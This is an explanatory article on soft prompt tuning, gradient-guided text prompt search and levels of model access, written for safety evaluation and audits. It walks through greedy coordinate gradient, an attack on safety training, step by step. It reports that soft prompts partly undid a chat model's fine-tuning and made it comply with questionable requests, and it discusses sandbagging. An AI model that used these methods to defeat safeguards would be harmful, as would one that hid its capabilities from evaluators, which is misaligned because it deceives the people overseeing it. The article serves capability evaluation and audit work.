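# Soft prompt tuning and hard prompt search: what white-box and black-box access to a language model make possible

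## What soft prompts, hard prompts and levels of access are

A prompt is the input that a person or program gives a language model. The same model may solve a problem with one prompt and fail with another, so researchers search for prompts automatically as well as writing them by hand. Some want the model to perform better, while safety testers want to know whether any input brings out a capability or behaviour that ordinary questions don't reveal. Using prompts to bring out what a model already has is called elicitation.

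Such a search can end in a hard prompt or a soft prompt. A hard prompt consists of real tokens, the units of text that a model works with, so anyone can type it. A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors (lists of numbers) used in place of the tokens' vectors, and it usually doesn't correspond to any text. A tester's access to the model determines which kind they can look for and how. Someone who can only send text and read replies has fewer options than a developer who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

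### One input on its way through a model

A program called a tokeniser cuts the input text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries or more, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one is split into several. If the input "At breakfast I like to drink" comes to six tokens, the model receives only six whole numbers, not the letters.

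Each number picks out one row of a large table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, the vector that represents it in the model. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) uses Google's T5 models, the largest of which has 11 billion weights and 4,096 numbers in each embedding. In that model, the six tokens become a grid of 6 by 4,096 numbers.

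The grid then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from the old ones, using the weights and mixing information between positions; the intermediate results are the model's activations. At the end the model computes one score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

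where zᵢ is the logit of token i. After the breakfast sentence, "coffee" might get a probability of 0.40 and "green" 0.02. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the computation again for the next one.

### The loss and its gradient

Now suppose a tester wants the sentence to continue with "green tea". That phrase is the target, the output that the search tries to make the model produce. To compare candidate prompts the tester needs a number that shows how close each one comes, and the usual choice is the token-forcing loss, the negative log-probability that the model gives to the target:

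L(P) = −log p(y | P, x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | P, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input, P is the prompt in front of it, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the target. If "green" has a probability of 0.02 and "tea" has a probability of 0.5 after "green", the whole target has a probability of 0.01 and the loss is about 4.6 (using natural logarithms). Putting "I gave up coffee years ago" in front might raise the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.9, which would give the target a probability of 0.54 and lower the loss to about 0.62. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to produce the target. The formula does not take into account whether the target is true.

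A tester can use the loss to measure how good a prompt is, and the gradient to work out how to improve it. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each input value or weight changes. It is computed by backpropagation, which starts after an ordinary forward run and works backwards from the loss through the layers, applying the chain rule at each step to get a derivative for every number involved. Backpropagation needs the model's weights and activations, so outsiders normally can't compute gradients.

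The saving is very large. Lester and colleagues used soft prompts of 100 vectors by default, which in their largest model comes to 409,600 numbers. A tester who could only measure the loss would have to nudge those numbers one at a time, at the price of 409,600 extra runs, to estimate a single gradient. Backpropagation gets the exact gradient from one run forward and one back. (Methods that do without gradients have to avoid this cost some other way, for instance by searching far fewer dimensions.)

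### Why a soft prompt does not fit through a text box

Lester and colleagues define the soft prompt as a matrix with p rows placed in front of the embedded input, which has n rows, one for each token. The model processes all p + n rows as if they had come from text. Training changes only the p new rows, to make the target more probable, and leaves the model's weights fixed. For the 11-billion-weight model, a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trainable numbers. A related method, prefix tuning, puts trained vectors into every layer, not just at the input.

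The trained rows need not match rows of the embedding matrix, and they seldom do. One can look up the real token nearest to each trained row, but Lester and colleagues could interpret little of their prompts this way, apart from some words they had used as starting values.

A text interface cannot accept such vectors. It takes a string, the tokeniser turns the string into whole numbers, and each number selects an existing row of the embedding table, never a point between rows. Typing out the vector's decimals does not help, because the digits would be tokenised and embedded as ordinary text. The limit comes from the interface, not the model, so a company could build a service that takes vectors directly, and one well-known method, discussed later, assumes such a service.

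Every hard prompt is also a possible soft prompt, because a tester with access to the embedding layer can copy in the rows for its tokens, but not every soft prompt is a hard prompt. The best soft prompt of a given length therefore has a loss at least as low as the best hard prompt of that length, although a real search may stop well short of either. The number of hard prompts of a given length is finite but too large to list, since twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow roughly 10⁹⁴ combinations. A soft prompt can move a small distance along a gradient, whereas a hard prompt can change only by whole tokens, so the gradient can only help choose which token to swap.

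### Levels of access

Security testers have long sorted access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies these categories to AI audits. Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access is full access to weights, activations and gradients, including the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). For prompt search, a finer division into five levels is more useful.

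With **text-only access**, the tester sends text and gets text back. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also counts as black-box several arrangements that give the tester more than this: a version of the model without harmlessness training, snapshots from different points in training, the model's raw written reasoning, and a switch that turns off the safety filters. These change which system the tester queries or how much of its text comes back, but the tester still cannot see the model's internals.

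**Token probabilities.** The interface also returns the probabilities or logits behind the text, which matter a great deal in a prompt search. A target with a probability of one in a thousand appears about once in a thousand samples, so a tester who sees only text can hardly tell a prompt that doubles that probability from one that has no effect. A tester who sees the target's probabilities can calculate the loss directly. If the interface lists only the few most likely tokens, an unlikely target may be missing, and much of this advantage is lost. Charnock and colleagues point out that these numbers can expose details of the model's architecture, which gives companies a reason to withhold them.

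**A fine-tuning service** trains a copy of the model on examples the customer uploads, then lets the customer query that copy without giving them its weights or gradients. A provider can offer fine-tuning without token probabilities, or the reverse, so this level does not rank strictly above access to token probabilities. Unlike a prompt search, fine-tuning gives the tester a changed model, whose behavior is only indirect evidence about the original.

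With what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, a tester can run any process on the model, including backpropagation, but can't copy the weights, which stay on the developer's machines. A developer might provide this access through a special interface or in a secure room on its own premises.

With access to the **full weights**, the tester has a copy of the model. According to Casper and colleagues, this adds no further technique, only the ability to copy the weights. In practice, it also means no one else sets the budget, watches the queries or ends the session.

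Authors define these labels differently. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well defences withstand attacks, uses "black-box (with logits)" for an attacker who sees logits and "generation only" for one who sees only text. Under the definitions above, the attacker with logits has grey-box access. Authors also classify fine-tuning differently. Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box and de facto white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box and only fine-tuning with a custom loss function under white-box. Readers of a report most need to know what the tester could send and what came back, which they can't learn from the label alone.

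| Search method | Text output only | Token probabilities | Fine-tuning service | Computation, no copying | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search that scores the replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trying text prompts found on another model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text search that scores the target's probability | No | Yes | Only if it returns probabilities | Yes | Yes |
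| Training on chosen examples (changes the weights) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soft prompt search without gradients | No | Only if it takes vectors | Only if it takes vectors and returns probabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Text search guided by gradients | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Soft prompt training by backpropagation | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### Soft does not mean white-box

A soft prompt requires an interface that accepts vectors as input, while computing a gradient requires a backward pass through the model. Because these requirements are separate, it is too simple to call soft prompts the white-box method and hard prompts the black-box one. Researchers have built methods for all four combinations of soft or hard prompts with or without gradients.

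| | With gradients | Without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft prompt** | Prompt tuning | Black-Box Tuning |
| **Hard prompt** | Greedy coordinate gradient | GrIPS |

Prompt tuning, the method of Lester and colleagues, fits the rule. So does GrIPS (Gradient-free Instructional Prompt Search), which breaks an instruction into phrases, edits them, and keeps an edited version only if it does better. *A Survey for LLM Tuning Methods*, by Nakajima, Kim and colleagues, lists GrIPS among the methods that need only to send text to the model and read the text it returns.

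The other two methods break it. Black-Box Tuning, introduced by Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022) in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, trains soft prompts without gradients by proposing vectors and observing the loss. Despite its name, the method needs more than black-box access as defined above, because it assumes a service that accepts a continuous prompt and returns logits. Nakajima and colleagues therefore classify it as grey-box tuning and note that it cannot run on models that accept only natural language. Few testers will encounter a commercial service that offers such access, so the method matters here mainly because it shows that soft prompts can be trained without backpropagation.

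Greedy coordinate gradient, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradients to choose token swaps in a piece of text. This combination of gradient search and ordinary text probably matters most for safety, because finding the prompt requires a backward pass through some model, while using it only requires the ability to send text. A person can run the search on a model they have downloaded and then try the resulting prompt on a service that shows them only replies, though it may not work there. A soft prompt can't be used on such a service because it needs an interface that accepts vectors.

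Some methods fit more than one of these categories. InstructZero, another method in the survey by Nakajima and colleagues, searches over soft prompt vectors for an open model without using gradients. It has the open model turn the soft prompt into a written instruction and sends that instruction to a closed model, so the closed model receives only text.

### Who holds which access

The developer has the weights and can use every method in the table. Most others have less, though how much less varies.

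Charnock and colleagues say that outside evaluators are often restricted to black-box access, but several arrangements in 2026 went further. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

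These descriptions do not specify which prompt searches an evaluator can run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, under which METR's access includes sampling from checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), while Goodfire will analyse the model's internals. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, sampling from a checkpoint is black-box access, even if the checkpoint is secret. Analysing internals requires at least access to activations, but may not include permission to compute gradients.

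A commercial API, the interface through which programs query a model, gives customers text and sometimes token probabilities or a fine-tuning service. Around late 2024, Nakajima and colleagues classed Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as black-box, and OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards as grey-box because they returned log-probabilities. A provider can add or withdraw such features at any time, so a tester has to check what the API returns on the day of the test.

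Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has full white-box access to it, so they can use all four cells of the grid. The developer cannot take that access back. The model card for OpenAI's *gpt oss*, a family of open-weight models, acknowledges that after release, determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, and OpenAI could not add further safeguards or revoke access.

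## How to train a soft prompt by backpropagation

Researchers first trained soft prompts to save storage, and later used them to test what a model can do. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, so a company with a hundred tasks has to store a hundred copies of the model. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) kept the model's weights fixed and trained a short sequence of vectors for each task. They trained vectors that made GPT-2, a language model from 2019, turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences. These vectors were in every layer and contained about 0.1% as many numbers as the model's weights. Prefix-tuning scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written reference texts, while full fine-tuning scored 68.2. On summaries of news articles, with a different model, prefix-tuning did slightly worse than full fine-tuning.

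Li and Liang also tried training vectors at the input only. The BLEU score fell to 62.2 with ten vectors, and they concluded that the input layer alone was not expressive enough. Three months later, Lester and colleagues showed that training only input vectors can be enough if the model is large. They compared soft prompts with full fine-tuning in five sizes of T5 on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks. The small models did clearly worse with a soft prompt than with fine-tuning. The gap narrowed as the models grew and was gone at 11 billion weights, even though soft prompt tuning trained over 20,000 times fewer numbers per task. They tested only the T5 family, so 11 billion may not be the threshold for other models.

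### The procedure

Suppose a tester trains a soft prompt to find out whether a model with 7 billion weights and embeddings of 4,096 numbers can put a list of words in alphabetical order.

1. Collect lists of words, pair each with the same words in order, and divide the pairs into a training set, a development set for making choices and a test set for the final score. The loss is the token-forcing loss on the ordered list, averaged over a batch of pairs.
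2. Choose the number of vectors, say ten.
3. Give the vectors starting values. Together they form a matrix P with 10 rows and 4,096 columns.
4. Freeze the model's weights, so that training can change only P.
5. Put P in front of each embedded input in a batch and run the model forward. If a list and its ordered version have 60 tokens between them, the model processes 70 rows. The probabilities it gives to the tokens of the correct answer determine the loss.
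6. Backpropagate from the loss to the input, and keep only the derivatives for P.
7. Move P a small step against the gradient. In the simplest version, P ← P − η ∂L/∂P, where η is the learning rate. Then go back to step 5 with a new batch.
8. When the loss on the development set stops falling, fix P and score the model on the test set, once with P and once without.

A soft prompt of ten vectors, each of width 4,096, contains 40,960 trained numbers, about 0.0006% of the number of weights in a 7-billion-weight model. At two bytes per number, the soft prompt takes up 82 kilobytes and the model takes up 14 gigabytes.

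The computation shrinks much less, because every update still needs a forward and backward pass through the whole model. Li and Liang took 0.2 hours to go through 22,000 examples once with prefix-tuning and 0.3 hours with full fine-tuning. A soft prompt of 82 kilobytes is also small only compared with the model. The same space would hold about 80,000 characters of plain text, so the prompt might contain the answers itself. That possibility matters most when researchers use soft prompts to attack "unlearned" models, which developers have trained to forget something.

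### What speaks for each choice

**Length.** A longer prompt can specify more, but it can also memorise more of the training examples. Lester and colleagues tried 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. Most of their models needed more than one and gained little beyond 20, while the largest did well with just one. In Li and Liang's tests, the best length was 10 for the restaurant tables and 200 for the summaries. Longer prompts reduced the training loss further but gave slightly worse test scores, which usually indicates overfitting. A badly chosen length can also do much more harm. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, reports that eight vectors cut the score on one dataset from 27.6 to 5.9. The paper recommends including a length of zero in every comparison, which seems right for safety tests too.

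Lester and colleagues tried starting the soft prompt from random numbers, from the embeddings of common words, and from the embeddings of the task's answer labels. The labels worked best in smaller models, but at 11 billion weights the differences disappeared. When Li and Liang trained on few examples, random starts gave low and erratic scores, while real words gave much better ones. Even irrelevant words such as "elephant" helped, though relevant ones did slightly better. Starting from the labels, however, puts the possible answers into the prompt before training begins, so it is unsuitable for testing whether the model can find an answer unaided.

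**Optimiser and learning rate.** Lester and colleagues turned gradients into updates with an optimiser called Adafactor, and Li and Liang used AdamW. Both optimisers scale updates according to the size of recent gradients. The learning rate is harder to choose. Lester and colleagues set it to 0.3, whereas *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) used 0.00003, ten thousand times less, to train 40 vectors for Gemma 3 12B and 128 for Llama 3.1 8B. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but a tester clearly can't assume that one paper's value will work on another model. Li and Liang found that training their prefix directly was very sensitive to the learning rate and starting values. They therefore trained a smaller matrix and a large network that turned it into the prefix, then kept only the prefix. Lester and colleagues trained their soft prompt directly.

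**Placement.** In a model that processes text from left to right, each position can draw only on positions before it. Vectors in front of the input can therefore affect how the model processes both the input and the answer, while vectors between the two can affect only the answer. Li and Liang tried both placements, with vectors in every layer, and scored about two BLEU points higher with the vectors in front of the input. Placement also affects which theoretical limits apply, as explained below.

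**Held-out inputs.** Lester and colleagues used the development set both to decide when to stop training and to report their scores, which tends to inflate scores slightly. An evaluator needs the separate test set from step 1, and ideally some inputs of a different kind. When Lester and colleagues trained on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested on questions about textbooks, the soft prompt scored 66.8 and full fine-tuning scored 54.3. The two methods were within two points of each other on most of the other outside datasets.

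### Using length to measure distance

A short soft prompt saves resources for a company adapting a model. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) uses the prompt's length to measure how easily a behaviour can be reached from the model's inputs. If one vector is enough to produce the behaviour, it must be easy to reach, whereas a behaviour that takes hundreds of vectors is hard to reach. Fine-tuning is less suitable for this measurement because it changes the model's internal operation and may add abilities the model lacked.

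Nordby calls the measure conditional distance. For a model M, a set of training data D and a loss threshold T, it is the smallest number of vectors n that brings the loss down to the threshold:

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }

Many tasks have no obvious threshold. For these Nordby uses saturation, the length at which one more vector stops making a meaningful difference:

S(M, D) = min { n : L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n + 1) ≤ ε }

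Here ε is the smallest drop in loss that the tester cares about. (Nordby's printed formula has the subtraction the other way round, so any prompt whose loss was still falling would count as saturated.)

The simplest test was to make a model repeat a fixed string over and over. These are the losses for the 410-million-weight model in Pythia, a family of small open models:

| String to repeat | No vectors | 1 vector | 4 vectors | 16 vectors | 64 vectors |
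|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Five tokens | 17.3 | 2.24 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 0.0236 |
| Nine tokens | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |

A loss of 19.8 corresponds to a probability of about one in 400 million for each correct token. One vector raises that probability to about 85%, and four vectors make it nearly certain. If the threshold is 0.01, the conditional distance of the one-token string is more than one and at most four. Nordby didn't try two or three vectors, so the exact distance is unknown.

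At the same threshold, 64 vectors are enough for the nine-token string but not for the five-token string, which makes the shorter string look further away. Nordby attributes this to unstable training and expects better settings to remove it. The formula uses the lowest loss that n vectors can achieve, but an experiment gives only the loss that the optimiser reached. The measured distance is therefore an upper limit, because poor training can make a behaviour look further away than it is but not closer.

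A falling loss also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has the ability being tested. In a chess test, the loss of Nordby's 70-million-weight model fell from 2.99 with no soft prompt to 0.994 with 512 vectors, and then stopped improving. Even the best prompted model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby attributes the lower loss to improvements in surface features, such as the way moves are written.

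Nordby also tested whether a soft prompt could improve the prediction of ordinary text, which should not improve much because pretraining already optimises it. On text from the collection used to train Pythia, the 410-million-weight model had a loss of 2.64 without a soft prompt and 2.66 with any number of vectors from 1 to 64. An improvement would have been a warning sign, possibly of sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true capability during an evaluation. Nordby reports no such sign, but attributes the slight increase in loss to noisy or incomplete training, so the search may have been too weak to find a small improvement.

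In the experiment closest to a safety test, Nordby used TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-weight model that exists in a pretrained version and a version fine-tuned for chat. Nordby trained soft prompts to make the chat version predict ordinary web text again, as a harmless stand-in for undoing safety training. When both versions had soft prompts of 64 vectors, the gap in loss between them was about two thirds smaller than without soft prompts. The chat version's loss fell from 2.3342 to 2.2935, and the pretrained version's fell from 2.3097 to 2.2848. The chat version therefore ended below the pretrained version's original loss, but more than half of its gain was probably adaptation to the web text, which differed somewhat from the pretrained version's original training data.

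The chat version also kept some of its habits, such as slipping into dialogue, but became far more willing to comply with questionable requests. Nordby takes this as evidence that fine-tuning is often shallow enough for an input to undo, though the evidence from this small model supports only a partial reversal.

### Separating knowledge from format

*Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (Erkan, Boll and colleagues, 2026) addresses the disadvantage that base models (models with pretraining but no instruction training) face on the many benchmarks that accept answers only in a fixed format. Erkan's blog post of the same title gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that requires the final number after four hash signs. A base model correctly works out that a child has 16 seashells, but instead of stopping, it repeats the question and adds wrong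 answers, so the benchmark marks it wrong.

The remedy is to use a short soft prompt and train it briefly, so that the model can pick up the format without learning the subject. Erkan and colleagues train ten vectors for 80 steps on about 640 examples from the benchmark's training set, which takes about a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion weights. They then apply the vectors to the test questions.

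To check whether that worked, they scored knowledge and format separately on 7 models and 7 datasets. For multiple-choice questions, knowledge accuracy measures how often the model gives the correct option the highest probability, regardless of what it writes. For open questions, another language model judges whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the reply. Format accuracy rose to between 90% and 100%, levelling off after about 40 steps on multiple-choice tasks and 80 on open ones, while knowledge accuracy stayed flat.

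The flat line is good evidence that the vectors added little knowledge, especially for multiple choice. On open questions, a rambling reply has several chances to include the right answer, so the judge may overrate the model before training and miss a small gain afterwards. A low score from a plain text prompt can be due to format alone. Erkan and colleagues found that soft prompts brought out knowledge that three worked examples in the prompt did not. Base models' scores with soft prompts also predicted their ranking after full post-training better than their scores with ordinary prompts did.

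### Whether a model can hide a capability from a soft prompt

Nordby goes much further, arguing that a differentiable model "cannot hide features of its implementation from soft prompts" because gradient descent was able to train the model in the first place. If this were right, failing to find a soft prompt that elicits a capability would be strong evidence that the model lacks it, which is often what a developer wants to show.

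The claim is partly plausible. In a text-only test, a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have done the task. Backpropagating through the computation that produced the refusal shows which changes to the input would make the refusal less likely. The model has no separate step that could block this information.

The success of gradient descent in pretraining doesn't guarantee that it can train a soft prompt. Pretraining finds good values for a model's weights over an enormous number of updates, while prompt tuning keeps the weights fixed and has only a few thousand updates to find the right 40,960 input numbers. A gradient gives only the slope of the loss at the current point. If a model showed some ability only after one exact phrase, the loss might be almost flat everywhere except near that phrase, and a search that began elsewhere would have almost no slope to follow.

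Soft prompts have failed on models that probably had most of the needed ability. The original T5 models had learned to fill gaps in text, with special marker tokens in their outputs. When Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts on these models, only two of the five sizes worked well. On many tasks, the three middle sizes never produced a valid answer label and scored 0%. After the models were trained further to continue ordinary text, but not on the tasks themselves, soft prompts worked reliably at every size. The original failures were consistent across three runs, so repeating the training would not have revealed that the models could do better. Nordby lists sensitivity to training settings and the risk of stopping too early as limitations, and most of Nordby's tasks did not train to convergence.

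Better optimisation would not remove every obstacle. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved a limit that comes from attention, the operation by which a model mixes information between positions. At position i, an attention head gives each position j a weight Aᵢⱼ. The weights come from a softmax, so they add up to one, and the head's output tᵢ is the weighted sum of a value vector from each position. A trained vector in front adds one more term to the softmax's denominator and leaves the other numerators alone. If it takes a share a of the attention and has the value vector v, then:

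A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − a) Aᵢⱼ

t′ᵢ = a v + (1 − a) tᵢ

Suppose an attention head gives three words weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a soft prompt takes half the attention, their weights fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so the first word still gets twice as much as the second. Within that layer, the prompt can draw attention away from the words and push the output in a fixed direction, but unlike fine-tuning, it cannot change which of the three words gets the most attention.

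Petrov and colleagues tested what this means for very small transformers, using prefix-tuning, which is at least as powerful as a soft prompt at the input. They trained one model to sort digits in ascending order, then tried to make it sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy and prefix-tuning 0%. Another model had learned four tasks but couldn't tell which one was wanted. A one-vector prefix picked out any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. With a prefix, a larger model reached 93% accuracy on a new task that combined two old ones, sorting the digits and adding one to each, but only 1% on a counting task that needed a new skill. On a smaller model, a method that adjusts the weights reached 92% on the counting task with exactly as many trained parameters as the prefix, so the prefix didn't fail because it had too few parameters.

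These experiments partly support using soft prompts in evaluation. The model that couldn't sort in descending order had never learned to, so the failed search correctly indicated a missing ability. Petrov and colleagues suggest that if prefix-tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks a skill the task requires.

Coin-flip experiments in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) are harder to reconcile with that inference. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues trained small models to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. Six soft vectors then made a model predict optimally for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, which none of the 64 possible hard prompts of the same length could do. But when the coin was equally likely to have a bias of 20% or 80%, fine-tuning reached the optimum and no soft prompt did, even with 25 vectors, although the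 model could already handle each coin separately.

Genewein and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to a statistician who updates on evidence. A prompt acts as evidence, and more evidence narrows the statistician's belief towards one coin bias. No sequence of flips can leave the statistician believing that the bias is either 20% or 80% and nothing in between. The theory strictly covers only hard prompts, but the soft prompts had the same limitation.

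It is uncertain how far these limits apply to large models. Petrov and colleagues note that a prefix can change attention in later layers by changing their inputs, and they leave large models to future work. Their proof also may not cover a soft prompt placed after the input. One recent result suggests that soft prompts can achieve a lot in practice. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) trained a soft prompt to make a GPT-OSS model imitate a version with extra reinforcement learning on mathematics. The soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models' next-token probabilities, mainly by making the model question and check its intermediate results. Written instructions to check its work closed at most 2.1%.

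Soft prompts can also produce behavior that the model didn't learn in training. Genewein and colleagues used them to get nearly optimal predictions of coin flips from a transformer with random weights. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a suitable soft prompt can make even a single untrained attention layer approximate a very broad class of functions. Researchers who find a soft prompt that works therefore need further checks before they attribute the result to what the model learned.

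A failed search is some evidence that the model lacks the ability if the tester has varied the prompt's length, its starting values and the learning rate, and if the same set-up succeeds on a similar ability that the model is known to have. A short fine-tuning run is a useful further check because it doesn't share the soft prompt's limits on attention. If fine-tuning succeeds where the soft prompt failed, either the model already had the ability and the soft prompt missed it, or fine-tuning taught it. Success after only a few examples would suggest that the model already had the ability.

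## How to search for a text prompt with gradients

A tester cannot type a soft prompt into a text interface, but might try to convert it into text by replacing each trained vector with the nearest token embedding, a step called rounding or projection. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) reports that this makes a well-trained soft prompt perform much worse. Gradient-based text searches therefore must account for real tokens throughout the search, not just at the end.

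### Why rounding fails

Every token's embedding has a region around it where vectors are closer to it than to any other token's embedding. Infinitely many soft prompts therefore round to the same text, and they can have very different effects.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how different. They trained soft prompts to make GPT-2 perform five classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and added a penalty that kept each prompt P close to a text of their choice:

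L′(P) = L(P) + γ ‖P − E(text)‖² / n

Here E(text) is the grid of embeddings for the chosen text, n is its length in tokens, and γ sets the weight of the penalty. The experiments used 62 irrelevant texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. On four of the five tasks, the trained prompts rounded to text that overlapped at least 94% with the chosen text, but lost no more than about 2% of their accuracy on average. One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89% accuracy, even though it rounded exactly to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Prompts that rounded to a correct description of their task did no better than the others.

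These mismatches show that an auditor can't rely on the nearest text to learn what a soft prompt does. The penalty forced them, however, so the experiment doesn't show what an ordinary soft prompt rounds to. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a developer could present a soft prompt's harmless-looking nearest text as its description while the prompt does something else. The mismatch was also easier to produce in larger models. The loss of accuracy on film reviews fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

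Rounding also moves every vector to its nearest token at once. Because training adjusts the vectors to work together, this might be harmful even if moving any one of them alone would matter little.

### AutoPrompt

A search that uses only real tokens needs no rounding, but testing every possible token swap would take too long. The search can instead use the gradient to estimate the effects of all the swaps at once.

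Suppose position i of the prompt contains token a, with embedding E_a, and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. If token b replaces token a, the loss changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ (E_b − E_a) · gᵢ

This first-order estimate assumes that the loss keeps the slope it has at the current prompt. One backward pass gives gᵢ for every position, and a matrix multiplication then gives the estimates for the whole vocabulary.

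HotFlip, an early method, makes the swap with the best estimate, as *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) explains. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) added a test of the estimates. Their method works on one position at a time, shortlisting the tokens with the best estimates, running the model with each, and keeping the one that performs best. It makes the shortlist with one batch of examples and tests it on another, so it is less likely to choose a token that suits only a few examples.

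Shin and colleagues used AutoPrompt to find out how much BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in blanks in text, had learned about sentiment. They gave the model a film review, then the tokens the search had found, then a blank. With the best prompt, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand. BERT's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 82.3%. The comparison favours the search because it used thousands of labelled reviews and chose which words would count as positive or negative answers, while the researchers wrote only one prompt by hand.

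The best prompt for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which a person probably wouldn't think of. Shin and colleagues treat a prompt's score as a lower bound on the knowledge a model contains, because a better prompt might exist.

### One step of greedy coordinate gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the same estimate as AutoPrompt but considers every position at each step. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* as an attack on safety training, but the procedure works with any target.

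The example sentence is again "At breakfast I like to drink", and the target is "green tea". The model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The prompt in front of the sentence starts as 20 tokens, all exclamation marks, and the loss is 4.6. A single step goes as follows.

1. **Gradient.** Write each prompt token as a one-hot vector, a row of 32,000 numbers with a one at the token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this row by the embedding matrix gives the token's embedding, so backpropagation can continue past the embedding to the one-hot vector. One forward and one backward pass produce a grid of 20 by 32,000 derivatives.
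2. **Estimate.** For each position, subtract the current token's derivative from every other token's. By the chain rule, the result is the same estimate as in the formula above.
3. **Shortlist.** At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the lowest estimated loss. This leaves 5,120 swaps.
4. **True evaluation.** Draw 512 of these at random. Make each swap in its own copy of the prompt, and run the model forward to measure the actual loss.
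5. **Keep the best.** The copy with the lowest loss becomes the prompt for the next step.

Three of the 512 swaps might turn out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Position | New token | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | "leaf" | −1.8 | −0.4 |
| 3 | "cup" | −1.2 | +0.3 |
| 16 | "Japan" | −0.9 | −1.1 |

If no other swap gives a lower loss, "Japan" replaces the exclamation mark at position 16. The loss falls to 3.5, meaning the probability of "green tea" rises from about 1% to 3%. The swap with the best estimate would have lowered the loss much less, and the one with the second-best estimate would have raised it.

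In the algorithm as Zou and colleagues print it, the best copy replaces the current prompt even if its loss is higher than the current prompt's, so a tester should save the best prompt found so far. The tester should also check the finished prompt as text, because the tokeniser may divide the typed string differently. For example, if the search put "gre" and "en" side by side, the tokeniser might produce the single token "green", and the model would receive a different prompt from the one the search had tested.

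A 20-token prompt with a 32,000-token vocabulary has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps. Zou and colleagues tested 512 of them, or 0.08%, at each of 500 steps, for a total of 256,000 evaluations. Testing every swap at every step would have taken about 320 million. *Talking Nonsense* (2024), a study of gibberish prompts, also uses 256,000 evaluations, with 256 candidates per step and 1,000 steps.

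Even so, GCG takes much more compute than training a soft prompt. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, one GCG step takes about 170 times as much as one soft prompt update on the same input. For a model with 7 billion weights and inputs of 60 tokens, the 256,000 evaluations take roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations.

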